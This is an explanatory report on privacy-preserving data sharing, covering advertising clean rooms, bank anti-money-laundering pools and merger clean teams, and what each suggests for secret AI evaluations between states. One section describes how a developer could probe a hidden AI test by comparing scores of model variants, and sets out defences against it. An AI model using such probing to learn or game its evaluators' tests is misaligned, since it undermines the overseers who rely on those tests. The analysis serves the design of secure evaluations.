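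Google's *Noise injection* describes a similar method, which Google offers as an alternative to its overlap checks. The software caps each person's contribution, adds noise in proportion to the cap, and removes rows with fewer than about 20 people. Customers can compute the same result about ten times before the software starts to block them. Google counts a result as affected if the scale of the noise is more than 5% of the result's value. By that standard, noise with a scale of 30 people would affect any count below 600.

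### What researchers have found

Noise without a formal guarantee has a poor record of protecting privacy. Diffix, a commercial system for querying personal data, added several layers of noise and suppressed results for small groups. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) showed that an attacker could cancel out much of the noise by carefully pairing queries. The designers of Diffix also paid outside experts to look for weaknesses. *QueryCheetah* (2024) reports that experts found four and that much of the query language remained untested.

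Offering only a short, fixed list of totals does not remove the risk either. *DeSIA* (2025) develops attacks on such releases that try to infer a person's private attribute, or whether the person is in the data, from a limited set of published statistics. A fixed list does stop an attacker from choosing the two totals that isolate Anna, but it needs testing as a whole, as DataSHIELD's menu of functions does.

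Du and colleagues propose hiding the exact overlap by having both companies add dummy records to their lists. For lists of a million people with three identifiers and ε set at 1, their method needs 170 dummies for one match, or 425 if the companies plan to repeat the match six times. With the dummies added, the same attacks that had exposed up to 6% of memberships produced no successful inferences. The result is encouraging, but the same researchers designed the defence and ran the tests.

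A company could defeat this protection by leaving out its dummies. Du and colleagues therefore have each company run its part of the program in an enclave on its own computer and use attestation to prove that it added the dummies. The enclave does not need to keep anything secret, because the company already knows what is on its own machine.

*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) proves that an advertising system that remains useful for choosing an audience, showing advertisements and measuring results will leak some attribute of a campaign's audience, even if the measurements use differential privacy. For example, if an advertiser targets people with a certain illness, it can guess that anyone who clicks through to its website has that illness. Protecting the totals in the clean room doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the click.

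### The FTC's warning and the industry's reply

On 13 November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, wrote in a post that most data clean room services do not protect privacy by default. Companies have to configure each constraint themselves, and services often start by giving both parties full access to all the data, so a mistake can do serious harm. The staff also warned that clean rooms make it easy for a company to buy exactly the records it lacks, and add another place where data can leak.

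According to the post, if a company cannot lawfully disclose customer data by another method, it cannot lawfully disclose the data through a clean room either. The staff cited earlier FTC settlements over misleading privacy claims as a sign of how the agency treats such cases.

The product guides show that some limits apply by default, while others must be turned on. In AWS Clean Rooms, nobody can query a table until its owner has chosen a rule for it, but the owner must add minimum group sizes, limits on filtering and query budgets separately. *Set dataset analysis rules*, a guide from another clean-room provider, LiveRamp, describes a stronger default that blocks queries from showing any field labelled as personal data. However, LiveRamp's *Privacy preserving techniques and clean room results* explains that the minimum group size applies to a query's results only if the person who wrote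 the query has ticked a box, so a data holder relying on this limit must trust that person to turn it on.

Differential privacy can also fail without anyone noticing. Snowflake warns that if an account suspends a certain background task and someone later turns differential privacy on, it will seem to work but will not be secure. Customers would see noisy answers either way.

The industry mostly accepted the FTC's legal point but disputed how far its criticism applied. In AdMonsters' *The FTC Casts Shade on Data Clean Room Privacy Promises*, Richy Glassberg, who runs the compliance company SafeGuard Privacy, says "a clean room is not a washing machine". Ketch's *Clean room and privacy* (2024) also says that putting data into a clean room does not create permission to use it. Aqfer's *The Emperor has No Clothes!* (2024) says the FTC over-simplified the issue, and InfoSum's *How a data clean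 room does measurement tells you everything you need* blames "pretenders" that put the label on older technology. All these companies sell privacy or data services. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group, told AdExchanger that clean rooms are a tactic for convincing uninformed regulators that privacy is safe.

IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for digital advertising, published recommended practices for clean rooms in 2023. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy think tank, the guidance made whoever contributes a dataset responsible for its compliance with privacy law. The Forum contrasts this with the FTC's 2024 complaint against X-Mode, a location data broker, which suggested that companies receiving data may have duties too. Another open legal question, raised in *Data Clean Rooms*, a conference session by the related trade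 association IAB, is whether putting personal data into a clean room counts as a "sale" under privacy law.

Regulators appear to have done little about clean rooms since the 2024 post, which was not an enforcement action and was not signed by any commissioner. In August 2026 PPC Land's *Clean room* still described the post as the sharpest criticism of the technology, and there is no sign of a later case centred on a clean room. Day to day, companies probably have more to fear from their provider. Google's *Ads Data Hub Policies* forbid customers from trying to identify users and allow Google to suspend or end the access of those who break the rules. Losing access is a serious penalty for an advertiser that depends on Google, but the advertiser keeps anything it has already learned.

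### Differencing against a secret AI test

An AI developer could use differencing to find out what is in a secret test. Suppose its model answers 140 of 200 hidden questions correctly. The developer then trains a second version that differs only in refusing every question about nerve agents, and that version scores 133. The test must contain at least seven questions on nerve agents. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because each score covers all 200 questions.

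Capping the number of model versions is the most direct defence, and it suits a formal test, where both sides want a result for one agreed model. An overlap check for models would be harder to build than Google's, because the fingerprints of two models differ completely even if the models behave almost identically. The software would have to compare the models' answers inside the enclave and withhold the second score if only a few answers had changed.

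Noise would add little error to a single run. If ε is 1, the standard method adds an error of at most about 3 answers 95% of the time, or 1.5 percentage points on a 200-question test. The uncertainty from using only 200 questions is already about 6 points either way. But if twenty runs had to divide the same privacy budget equally, the error in each would grow to about 60 answers, or 30 points. The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. Governments may care more about hiding the subjects of a test than the wording of any question, and hiding a block of seven questions equally well would require seven times as much noise, about 10 points for a single run.

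Two of AWS's rules would suit rival governments. The first applies the stricter of two limits, so the governments would never have to agree on a common one. The second concerns changes to an existing project's membership, powers and approval settings. Members have been able to propose these since December 2025, but every member must approve a change before it takes effect, and the service logs the requests (AWS, 2025). Two states would want the same approval rule for the privacy budget, which can rise during a project in AWS Clean Rooms. They would also need to know that the software added the noise, since a single noisy score looks much like an exact one. Attestation could show this, as in the method of Du and colleagues, unless the government that owned the machine had tampered with the chip.

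## Banks against financial crime: joint analysis among competitors

Unlike companies in an advertising clean room, banks looking for money laundering often do not know whose customers they want to compare, because launderers spread their transactions over several banks and each bank sees only a fragment. Suppose banks must report cash deposits of €10,000 or more, and a gang has €90,000 to hide. Ten helpers each deposit €9,000, two at each of five banks, then keep a small fee and transfer the rest to one account abroad. Each bank sees two customers make an ordinary deposit and transfer, so only someone who could see all ten transfers arrive would notice the pattern.

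Criminals launder an estimated 2–5% of world output each year, and authorities seize less than 1% of that, according to *Project Aurora* (2023) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The BIS thinks monitoring fails largely because each institution looks only at its own payments. But banks cannot simply pool their records, because privacy and bank-secrecy laws protect customers and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Several projects have therefore tried to analyse payments jointly without letting the banks read each other's records.

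### Three ways to compute without sharing records

In federated learning, the banks train one model together and each bank's records stay on its own computers. Each bank improves a copy of the model using its own payments and sends the changed weights to a central server, which averages them:

w<sub>new</sub> = (n<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + …) / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + …)

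Here w<sub>k</sub> is bank k's version of a weight and n<sub>k</sub> is the number of payments it trained on. If a bank with 3 million payments sends 0.2 and one with 1 million sends 0.6, the new value is 0.3. The server sends the average back and the banks repeat the process. DataSHIELD fits a regression across hospitals in a similar way. However, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records from the weights a bank sends.

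Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own figures secret. For example, three banks might want to know how much one suspect received in total. Each bank splits its figure into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other banks.

| Amount (€) | Piece for bank A | Piece for bank B | Piece for bank C |
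|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A: 4,000 | 9,100 | −6,300 | 1,200 |
| Bank B: 7,000 | −2,500 | 5,400 | 4,100 |
| Bank C: 2,000 | 3,700 | 800 | −2,500 |
| Sum of pieces | 10,300 | −100 | 2,800 |

Each bank adds up its column and announces the sum. The three sums add up to €13,000, the correct total, and no bank has seen another's amount. Real systems choose the pieces so that no single piece reveals anything. The method needs no special chip or trusted host, which would suit rival states, but more complicated calculations require the parties to exchange many more messages. The method also doesn't limit what the answer reveals, so the banks would still need output rules.

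Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a simplified example, a bank could hide 40 by adding a secret 513 and hide 25 by adding a secret 208. A server that received 553 and 233 could add them to get 786, and the bank would subtract both secrets to get 65. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports multiplication, so it can in principle run any calculation, but it makes files much larger and computing slower. Whoever holds the decryption key can read everything, so the banks must agree on who holds it.

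### Project Aurora

The BIS's Project Aurora compared monitoring by single banks with joint monitoring. It used synthetic payments between people and businesses in several countries, with laundering schemes planted among them. In some schemes the money spread through a growing number of accounts and then converged, shrinking a little at each step as helpers took fees. Others used deposits below the reporting limit, as the gang had. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

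The team then searched for the launderers using three views of the data: one bank's payments, one country's, and every country's. It tested a set of fixed rules like those many banks use and four kinds of machine-learning model. The rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each bank worked alone, and the models found more than twice as many. The best model, a graph neural network that learns from the pattern of links between accounts, found about 80% when it used every country's payments.

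Those tests used unprotected data. To protect the data, the team first tried to encrypt everything homomorphically, but the encrypted payments were too large to process even with up to 70 GB of memory. An AI model would make this harder, since one with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 GB before encryption.

The team chose to have each bank encrypt account identifiers homomorphically and add random noise to the payment details before sharing them. It then tested four joint arrangements.

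| Arrangement | What leaves the bank | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| National pool | Protected payments, to a national server | About 60% | Close to the cross-border pool's |
| Cross-border pool | Protected payments, to one international server | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools linked by federated learning | Protected payments to a national server, and only model updates across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
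| Federated learning between all banks | Only model updates | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

Encryption and noise lowered the cross-border pool's performance by only about five percentage points compared with the unprotected data. The BIS reports up to three times more launderers found and up to 80% fewer false alarms, but this compares joint machine learning with separate fixed rules. Part of the gain comes from machine learning, which a bank can adopt alone. Supervised models, which learn from labelled examples of laundering, cut false alarms by about 40% at a single bank, the same as federated learning between all banks. The BIS also gives conflicting detection figures for federated learning between all banks. In one place it reports slightly under 70% of launderers found, and in another only twice as many as the rules found, which would be about half of the launderers.

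Federated learning did worse because it shares what the banks have learned about suspicious behaviour without linking their payment records, so the gang's ten transfers would still look unrelated. The pooled arrangements could trace the money, and only the cross-border pool could trace it between countries. The inability to link records matters less in an AI evaluation, where the model and the questions are in one place and nobody needs to link databases.

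The synthetic data made the task easier than it would be in real life. Every record was complete, every bank used the same format, and the launderers did not change their methods in response. The team also knew which accounts were used for laundering, so it could train and score its models on correct labels, whereas real banks have only suspicions and a few convictions.

The BIS acknowledges that encrypted personal data may still count as personal data in law, because someone with the key can identify the customer. It also warns that a joint system could attract criminals and hostile governments. The experiment did not settle whether alerts would stay on the central server, go to a national authority or return to each bank. That choice determines how much rivals learn about each other's customers.

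A second phase is meant to test the methods on real payments. In July 2025 the Bank for International Settlements used its *Project Aurora* page to invite case studies for a workshop that October, and the page still listed real-world trials as a goal. There is no sign that any have taken place.

### Swift's trials with 13 banks

Swift runs the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Its experiments involved 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, with Google Cloud as a technology partner. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), of Google Cloud, described a planned testing environment with synthetic data, due to open in the first half of 2025. The experiments took a year and used ten million synthetic transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025). Swift announced the results in September 2025.

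Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data sharing* reports two experiments. In one, the banks checked each other's intelligence on suspicious accounts in real time, which could stop a payment before it went through. In the other, they used federated learning to train a model to spot unusual payments. Plenitude Consulting's *Swift & Global Banks Trial AI for Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that this model was twice as effective at detecting fraud as one trained on a single institution's data.

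This is a fairer comparison than Aurora's, because both sides use machine learning. But a ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a doubling could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Synthetic fraud is also easier to find if the same assumptions shaped the data and the model. Swift does not appear to have published results from 2026 or from real payments.

Other projects have stopped at a similar point. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* describes a proof of concept in which BNY and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit tested federated learning on unusual transactions. The British and American governments ran prize challenges on privacy-enhancing technologies that ended in 2023, and in one track teams had to detect financial crime in synthetic payment data. Synthetic payments belong to no customer, so rival banks can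 share them without asking a regulator. Mock data is useful to two governments for the same reason, because they could rehearse an evaluation with a public model and public questions before either risked a secret. These projects suggest that such a rehearsal is much easier to arrange than the real evaluation.

### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

The Dutch banks ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank pooled real payments through Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), a company they set up in July 2020. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, the five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, and a six-month study had found the idea technically and legally feasible. TMNL searched pseudonymised payments for patterns that no single bank could see, while the banks kept running their own monitoring systems.

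TMNL had to decide how much to tell each bank. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) notes that too much detail in an alert would raise privacy and regulatory concerns, while too little would make it useless to the bank. For example, an alert that one of the gang's helpers had sent money to a suspicious account would be of little use without some facts about the other nine, most of whom were customers of other banks.

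It is difficult to say how well the pool worked, because no count of the launderers or networks it detected appears to be public. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024), an article by a TMNL employee, discusses the pool's impact and lessons.

The Dutch central bank and two ministries supported the project, according to *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, an article from ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering staff. But TMNL's legal position was weak from the start, because Dutch law required each bank to monitor its own customers' transactions and did not let it outsource the task. TMNL asked the central bank to treat monitoring as a series of steps, so that generating an alert would be separate from deciding what to do about it. A bill that the government sent to parliament in October 2022 would have allowed joint monitoring. The NVB,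 the Dutch banking association, had welcomed the proposal in a consultation for that reason, which implies that existing law did not allow it.

The Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the joint monitoring of so many people as disproportionate. Officials considered limiting it to high-risk customers, but the Dutch government warned in a note that this would be less effective and perhaps unworkable. In September 2023, Parliament postponed the bill until a new government took office.

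Meanwhile the EU was agreeing on an anti-money-laundering regulation that would override national rules. The Netherlands wanted each country to remain free to allow wider data sharing, but according to the government's answers to parliament (Dutch government, 2024), no other member state insisted on this. In an April 2024 letter on fighting money laundering, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2024), the finance minister wrote that none of the bill's provisions could stand in their existing form once the EU rules applied. He proposed keeping only a limit on cash payments.

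Campaigners also opposed the project. According to Human Rights in Finance.EU's *In gebreke stelling en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB* (2024), the group had asked the central bank in February to act against the five banks for illegal outsourcing. Members of parliament asked the minister whether TMNL's work was lawful. In the Dutch government's *Beantwoording specifieke vragen over gevolgen AML-pakket* (2024), he declined to say whether it counted as outsourcing, because the government does not interpret the law in individual cases.

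*Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the EU regulation. The regulation would not apply for another three years, and the Dutch agency that receives reports of suspicious transactions called the decision "premature", according to O'Donoghue. The banks may also have doubted their position under the law already in force. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* states that that law did not allow joint monitoring.

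### What the EU rules will allow

From 10 July 2027, Article 75 of the EU regulation will let banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties form partnerships to share information. The Dutch government's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket* compares these partnerships with the joint monitoring that the Dutch bill would have allowed.

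| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Firms with anti-money-laundering duties in any EU country and sector, and public bodies |
| Whose data | All customers, except private individuals' transactions under €100 | Customers linked to higher risk, and those whose risk a firm needs more information to judge |
| What data | All transactions, but no reports of unusual ones | Customer information, including transactions, owners and suspicious transactions |
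| Official check before starting | None, but independent audits during the work | The supervisor verifies the safeguards and the privacy assessment, with the privacy regulator where appropriate |
| Extra consent | None listed | The national financial intelligence unit must agree to the sharing of suspicious transactions |
| Use of results | Each bank must reach its own judgement, with no automatic decisions | Each firm must reach its own judgement and may not rely on shared information alone |

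The EU rules let firms share more information about fewer people. This helps banks that already suspect someone and want to compare what they know. It does much less to catch the gang in the opening example, whose helpers look like ordinary customers until someone links their transfers. Privacy regulators would reply that finding those helpers means searching everyone's payments, and that most of those people have done nothing wrong.

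The details are still unsettled. According to the Dutch government's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025), the Dutch central bank is working with other supervisors on EU guidance about Article 75, and privacy regulators are preparing their own interpretation. Ministers hope the two will eventually align. Several national financial intelligence units and banks are also exchanging information on specific cases in a pilot under existing law.

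Two governments could also use the approach in the last row of the table, agreeing that a joint system would produce only a score and that each would interpret the score for itself. This would be easier to accept than a system whose result automatically triggered a sanction.

### Singapore's COSMIC

Singapore changed its law before launching its COSMIC platform. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted the public in October 2021, and parliament amended the relevant act in May 2023. The authority launched COSMIC on 1 April 2024, the day the new provisions took effect. The authority's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform to Strengthen the Financial System's Defence* (2024) describes COSMIC as the first centralised platform of its kind in the world.

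The authority developed COSMIC with six large commercial banks. The platform initially covers the misuse of companies such as shell firms, laundering through international trade, and the financing of weapons proliferation together with sanctions evasion. *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, explains that the statute sets out when and how banks may share a customer's risk information, and protects legitimate customers and the confidentiality of the information. A bank can share only after it sees warning signs in the customer's profile or behaviour, so COSMIC, like the EU partnerships, starts from a suspicion.

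Sharing is voluntary in the first phase. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, the authority planned to add more banks and risks later and to make some sharing mandatory. A bank may prefer to receive its rivals' warnings without giving any of its own. Mandatory sharing addresses this problem, which encryption cannot solve.

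COSMIC relies mainly on law and on the authority that runs it to protect customer information. Banks share information about identified customers instead of computing on encrypted records, and any participant that misused it would have to answer to its own regulator. COSMIC shows that a statute can get competing banks to share information, but the authority does not appear to have published results, so it is unclear how many money launderers the platform catches.

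### Permission or cryptography?

These cases mostly support the claim that a lack of legal permission has held banks back more than a lack of cryptography. TMNL analysed real payments for about four years using ordinary computing and pseudonymised data, and stopped for legal reasons. COSMIC opened without advanced encryption because a statute allowed the data sharing. Aurora and Swift had more advanced methods but used only synthetic payments. Better encryption would not have kept TMNL running, since the outsourcing ban depended on who did the monitoring, regardless of how well the data were hidden.

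The claim is weaker for cross-border monitoring. Fully homomorphic encryption failed in Aurora for lack of computing capacity, and the team did not test secure multi-party computation. Federated learning avoids moving payment data abroad but misses the links between payments. Even with permission, banks would have had to choose between exposing more data and detecting less. Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies Workshop Proceedings* (2025) reports that participants named high cost and regulatory uncertainty as obstacles. Mastercard presented its use of fully homomorphic encryption against cross-border fraud at the workshop, so the technique can work for some narrower tasks.

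The Council of State objected to the scale of the monitoring. A system that could be shown to reveal nothing about innocent customers might have answered part of that objection. But regulators would first have to accept that encrypted records expose people less, and the BIS says the law is unclear on this point.

For two governments, permission is the easier part, because they can grant it themselves by agreement. But they lack an authority like Singapore's, which convenes the rivals, runs the machine and can punish any of them. The BIS brings its members together internationally, but has only done so around invented data. Swift, a co-operative that carries messages between banks in many countries, is closer to a working example of a host that its users own jointly. But it is based in Belgium and has to follow EU law, and in 2022 it disconnected several Russian banks because of EU sanctions.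 A jointly owned host for AI evaluations would face the same pressure from whichever country its computers were in.

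## Merger clean teams: trusted people who see both sides' data

Companies planning a merger have a problem like the banks', but they solve it with people instead of software. A buyer needs to know a rival's prices, customers and costs to work out what the rival is worth and how much the combined company could save. But the deal may fall through, and until it closes the two companies must keep competing. They appoint a clean team, a small group kept out of commercial decisions, to read the sensitive files and report its conclusions in a form that colleagues may see. A clean team can read whole contracts and ask follow-up questions, which the software in an advertising clean room cannot do, but its members remember what they read.

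### What the law forbids before a merger closes

Merging rivals can break two American laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price fixing, and it applies to the merging companies until their deal closes. Anyone harmed by their collusion can sue for three times the damage. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait while officials decide whether to object. A buyer that takes control during the waiting period is "gun-jumping". Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 a day.

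Sharing information can be a problem under either law, because it may help the companies collude and may also be evidence that the buyer has already taken over. A government complaint in the Federal Register (2025) lists practical signs of control, including making the target's everyday business decisions and obtaining its competitively sensitive information.

EU law is similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and the Merger Regulation requires companies to notify large deals and wait for the European Commission's approval before carrying them out. The Commission asks whether the buyer could exercise "decisive influence" before approval, which a legal note on JD Supra defines as the ability to determine the target's strategic commercial behaviour. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover, according to Competition Policy International's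 *EU Court Upholds Altice Gun-Jumping Fine*.

### A clean team agreement, clause by clause

In May 2026, the Swedish investment firm EQT was considering an offer for Intertek, a London company that tests and certifies products. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) set the rules for who could see the most sensitive files. Several bidders for British companies have published similar agreements. Tinicum's *Clean Team Agreement*, from another 2026 deal, opens with almost identical rules.

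**Membership.** Each side lists its employees on the team and its outside advisers. To add an employee, it must give the other side the person's name and job and get written consent. Under the agreement, twelve hours without a reply counts as consent. That deadline suits a takeover, but a government would want weeks to check a foreign official's background.

Clean team members must not be involved in pricing, sales, marketing, research or strategy in any business where the two sides compete. The parties can make limited exceptions in writing. If the deal fails, members must stay out of such work for twelve months after the talks end. Each employee signs a statement accepting the terms, but an outside firm can accept them for all its staff in one email.

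Under Atlas Holdings' *Clean Team Agreement* (2025), the party that supplies a document decides whether only the clean team may see it, provided that the decision is reasonable and in good faith. The agreement's examples of protected information include customer prices, the costs of individual projects, planned investments and trade secrets. It covers prices and margins that are "recent, current or proposed". Older prices are of little use to a rival in predicting the next bid.

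**Storage.** The supplier puts protected files in folders that only the clean team can open. These folders are in the virtual data room, an online store of documents for the deal.

Clean team members must send any report based on protected information to outside competition lawyers before sharing it with colleagues outside the team. The lawyers require them to remove details or combine figures until the report is no longer sensitive. If that is impossible, the information stays within the team.

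Combining two companies' figures without revealing either company's data is hard because each company already knows its own half. In a hypothetical merger of two manufacturers, the clean team calculates how much they would save if both paid the lower of their two prices for each input.

| Input | Company A buys | Company B buys | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 10,000 tonnes at €800 | 20,000 tonnes at €900 | €2.0 million |
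| Copper | 500 tonnes at €9,000 | 300 tonnes at €8,600 | €0.2 million |
| Freight | 4,000 loads at €600 | 6,000 loads at €550 | €0.2 million |

If the report gave the saving on steel, B's purchasing manager could divide €2 million by B's 20,000 tonnes and learn that A pays €100 less per tonne. A report that gave only the total saving of €2.4 million would hide the exact price. But the saving on steel cannot exceed the total, so the manager would still know that A pays at least €780, close to the true €800. This is the dominance problem that output checkers look for in research data centres. The lawyers could instead approve a range, such as €1 million to €5 million. The manager could then work out only that A pays at least €650.

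The lawyers who review a clean team's report work for the side that received the information, whereas in a research data centre the data holder's staff check what leaves. This arrangement is quick, and it works because the lawyers could lose their reputation or their licence by passing on a rival's prices. A developer would have little reason to trust a foreign government's lawyers in the same way.

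**Breach.** A side that improperly discloses or receives sensitive information must tell the other promptly, and both must cooperate to recover the information and stop its use. If a court or regulator demands protected information, the side that holds it must warn the other first, as far as the law allows. In an agreement between states, a government could pass a law requiring its officials to hand the information over without telling the other side.

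Clean team members must return or destroy the files within ten working days if the deal fails, if they leave the team, or if the party that supplied the files reasonably asks. The agreement exempts automatic backups and records that a firm must keep by law or under existing company policy.

**Enforcement.** English courts have exclusive jurisdiction, and EQT, whose funds are in Luxembourg, appointed a London company to accept court papers. The agreement sets no fixed payment for a breach, so Intertek would have to go to court, probably with evidence of its loss, before it could collect anything.

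### Omnicare v. UnitedHealth

A court examined safeguards of this kind after UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, bought its smaller rival PacifiCare in 2005. Both insurers were preparing to offer Medicare Part D, a new government-subsidised drug programme for elderly and disabled people, and negotiating with Omnicare, the country's largest supplier of medicines to nursing homes. Knowing each other's terms could have helped them act together to pay Omnicare less.

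*Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (N.D. Ill. 2009) describes the precautions UnitedHealth and PacifiCare took. One confidentiality agreement limited PacifiCare's confidential information to the UnitedHealth staff who were examining the deal. Another created a "clean room" for highly confidential material, open only to a smaller clean team. PacifiCare's outside antitrust lawyers reviewed its documents before UnitedHealth saw them. UnitedHealth's head of corporate development said he never saw PacifiCare's contracts with nursing-home pharmacies because his lawyers had forbidden it.

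Some useful information still got through. In answer to written questions, PacifiCare said it expected an average discount from pharmacies of 16% off the list price, the discount Omnicare later accepted. An actuary working for UnitedHealth also met PacifiCare's staff to discuss the programme's financial risks and learned PacifiCare's average bids. According to the Seventh Circuit's appeal decision, *Omnicare, Inc. v. Unitedhealth Group, Inc* (2011), he gave the staff UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope addressed to an executive who was not in the room. He then wrote a summary for UnitedHealth and withdrew from further work on Part D.

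UnitedHealth and PacifiCare signed their merger agreement on 6 July 2005. About a week later, PacifiCare broke off talks with Omnicare. UnitedHealth signed a contract with Omnicare at 12% off the list price, plus a fee for each prescription. In December, two weeks before the merger closed, Omnicare accepted PacifiCare's standard contract at 16% off, without the usual patient protections. After the merger, UnitedHealth dropped its own contract and joined PacifiCare's. Omnicare sued, alleging that the two insurers had formed a buyers' cartel.

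Omnicare lost in both courts. Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges* quotes the appeal court's view that the insurers had exchanged only "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel". Lawyers and a handful of executives received the prices, but the UnitedHealth manager responsible for pharmacy contracts did not. In January 2006 a UnitedHealth vice president emailed PacifiCare to ask whether it had a contract with Omnicare, which suggests that the restrictions had worked at least in his case.

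According to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals Releases Omnicare Decision Upholding Pretransaction Information Exchange* (2011), the appeals court worried that strict limits on sharing information before a merger would discourage companies from examining a deal properly, but that without limits they could use merger talks as a pretext for price fixing. It was the first American appeals court to consider the question, and the lower court had noted that almost no case law set standards for such talks.

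The insurers sometimes broke their confidentiality agreements. The lower court described the actuary as an outsider who did not appear to be a formal member of the team, while the appeals court described him as an employee of a UnitedHealth affiliate. His summary included PacifiCare's expected profit margin. He had written it quickly so that lawyers could remove anything sensitive, but the record doesn't show whether they ever read it. The insurers won because Omnicare could not produce enough evidence of an agreement to collude, which doesn't prove that nobody used what they had learned.

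Omnicare could make its case only because the court process gave it access to the insurers' internal messages, including an email in which a PacifiCare executive proposed discussing "sensitive items voice to voice". A government that suspected a rival's evaluators of misusing what they had seen would have no comparable way to read their email.

### Altice and PT Portugal

In December 2014 the telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal, a Portuguese telecoms company. It notified the European Commission in February 2015 and received conditional approval two months later. The Commission later investigated after press reports about Altice's conduct during that period. In 2018 it fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify the deal in time and half for not waiting for approval.

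The purchase agreement gave Altice vetoes over PT Portugal's business. According to the law firm Hengeler Mueller (2024), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed that these vetoes had allowed Altice to exercise decisive influence and that Altice had exercised it. Altice had also received sensitive information about PT Portugal, and the EU's General Court, which heard the first appeal, accepted that these exchanges had helped to demonstrate Altice's influence.

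Omnicare had to prove that the insurers had colluded, but the Commission did not need to show that Altice and PT Portugal had fixed a price. Cuatrecasas' *The General Court of the European Union upholds the fine* concludes that the mere possibility of decisive influence can be an offence. Such a rule is easier to enforce because a regulator can find most of the evidence in the contract. States could similarly make it a breach for an evaluator to hold a copy of the model weights, even if no one can prove it used them.

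The appeals took five years and reduced the fine only slightly. The General Court cut it by €6.22 million in 2021. In 2023 the Court of Justice took off another €3.1 million (Engel, Kuhn and Liu, 2023, *Gun-Jumping in M&A*), because the Commission had not explained why it set identical fines for two offences of different lengths. Altice still owed about €115 million.

### American enforcement in 2025 and 2026

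In January 2025 the US government accused three oil companies of gun-jumping. Verdun and XCL, which share management, had agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. According to the complaint, XCL immediately stopped EP from drilling new wells, and EP needed approval for any spending above $250,000. EP also sent its rivals daily reports on production and sales.

EP had a virtual data room but no effective limit on who could use its contents. Two days after signing, a Verdun sales and marketing employee used prices from the data room to suggest changes to what EP charged its customers. An EP employee kept consulting him while she negotiated the new contracts, and got his approval for them. A clean team agreement would have kept those files from him, since his job was selling a competing product.

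The companies agreed to pay $5.68 million without admitting the allegations. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) called this a record penalty for gun-jumping. In May 2025 the government asked the court to make the settlement final, according to the Justice Department's docket for *U.S. v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC, et al.* (2025).

The proposed settlement also works as guidance, although it binds only these three companies. In any later deal with a competitor, they may seek sensitive information that they need for ordinary checks or planning if

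- antitrust lawyers supervise the exchange;
- a confidentiality agreement limits the information to that purpose and to the people doing the work;
- nobody directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product receives it; and
- the recipient deletes or destroys it if the deal fails.

Intertek's agreement follows the same pattern but is looser in places: it allows agreed exceptions for people in commercial jobs and lets the parties keep automatic backups. The American settlement also lets officials inspect the companies' records and interview their employees, and requires the companies to report any violation within ten business days of learning of it. These powers would be valuable in an agreement between states, but no government is likely to give a rival's inspectors access to its officials' records.

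Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) covers a July 2026 settlement with Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, whom the FTC accused of structuring a deal to avoid notifying the agency. The case shows that US antitrust agencies still punish companies that try to avoid merger review, though it did not concern an exchange of information.

### What people notice and what they remember

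Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to check for in advance. Suppose a program adds up a target company's contracts and reports €50 million in secure yearly revenue. A lawyer on the clean team who reads the largest contract might notice that the customer can cancel it if the company changes owner. Someone reading a model's answers in an AI test could notice that the answer key is wrong, or that the model seems to have recognised the test. EscrowAI's performance report doesn't let the developer look for such problems.

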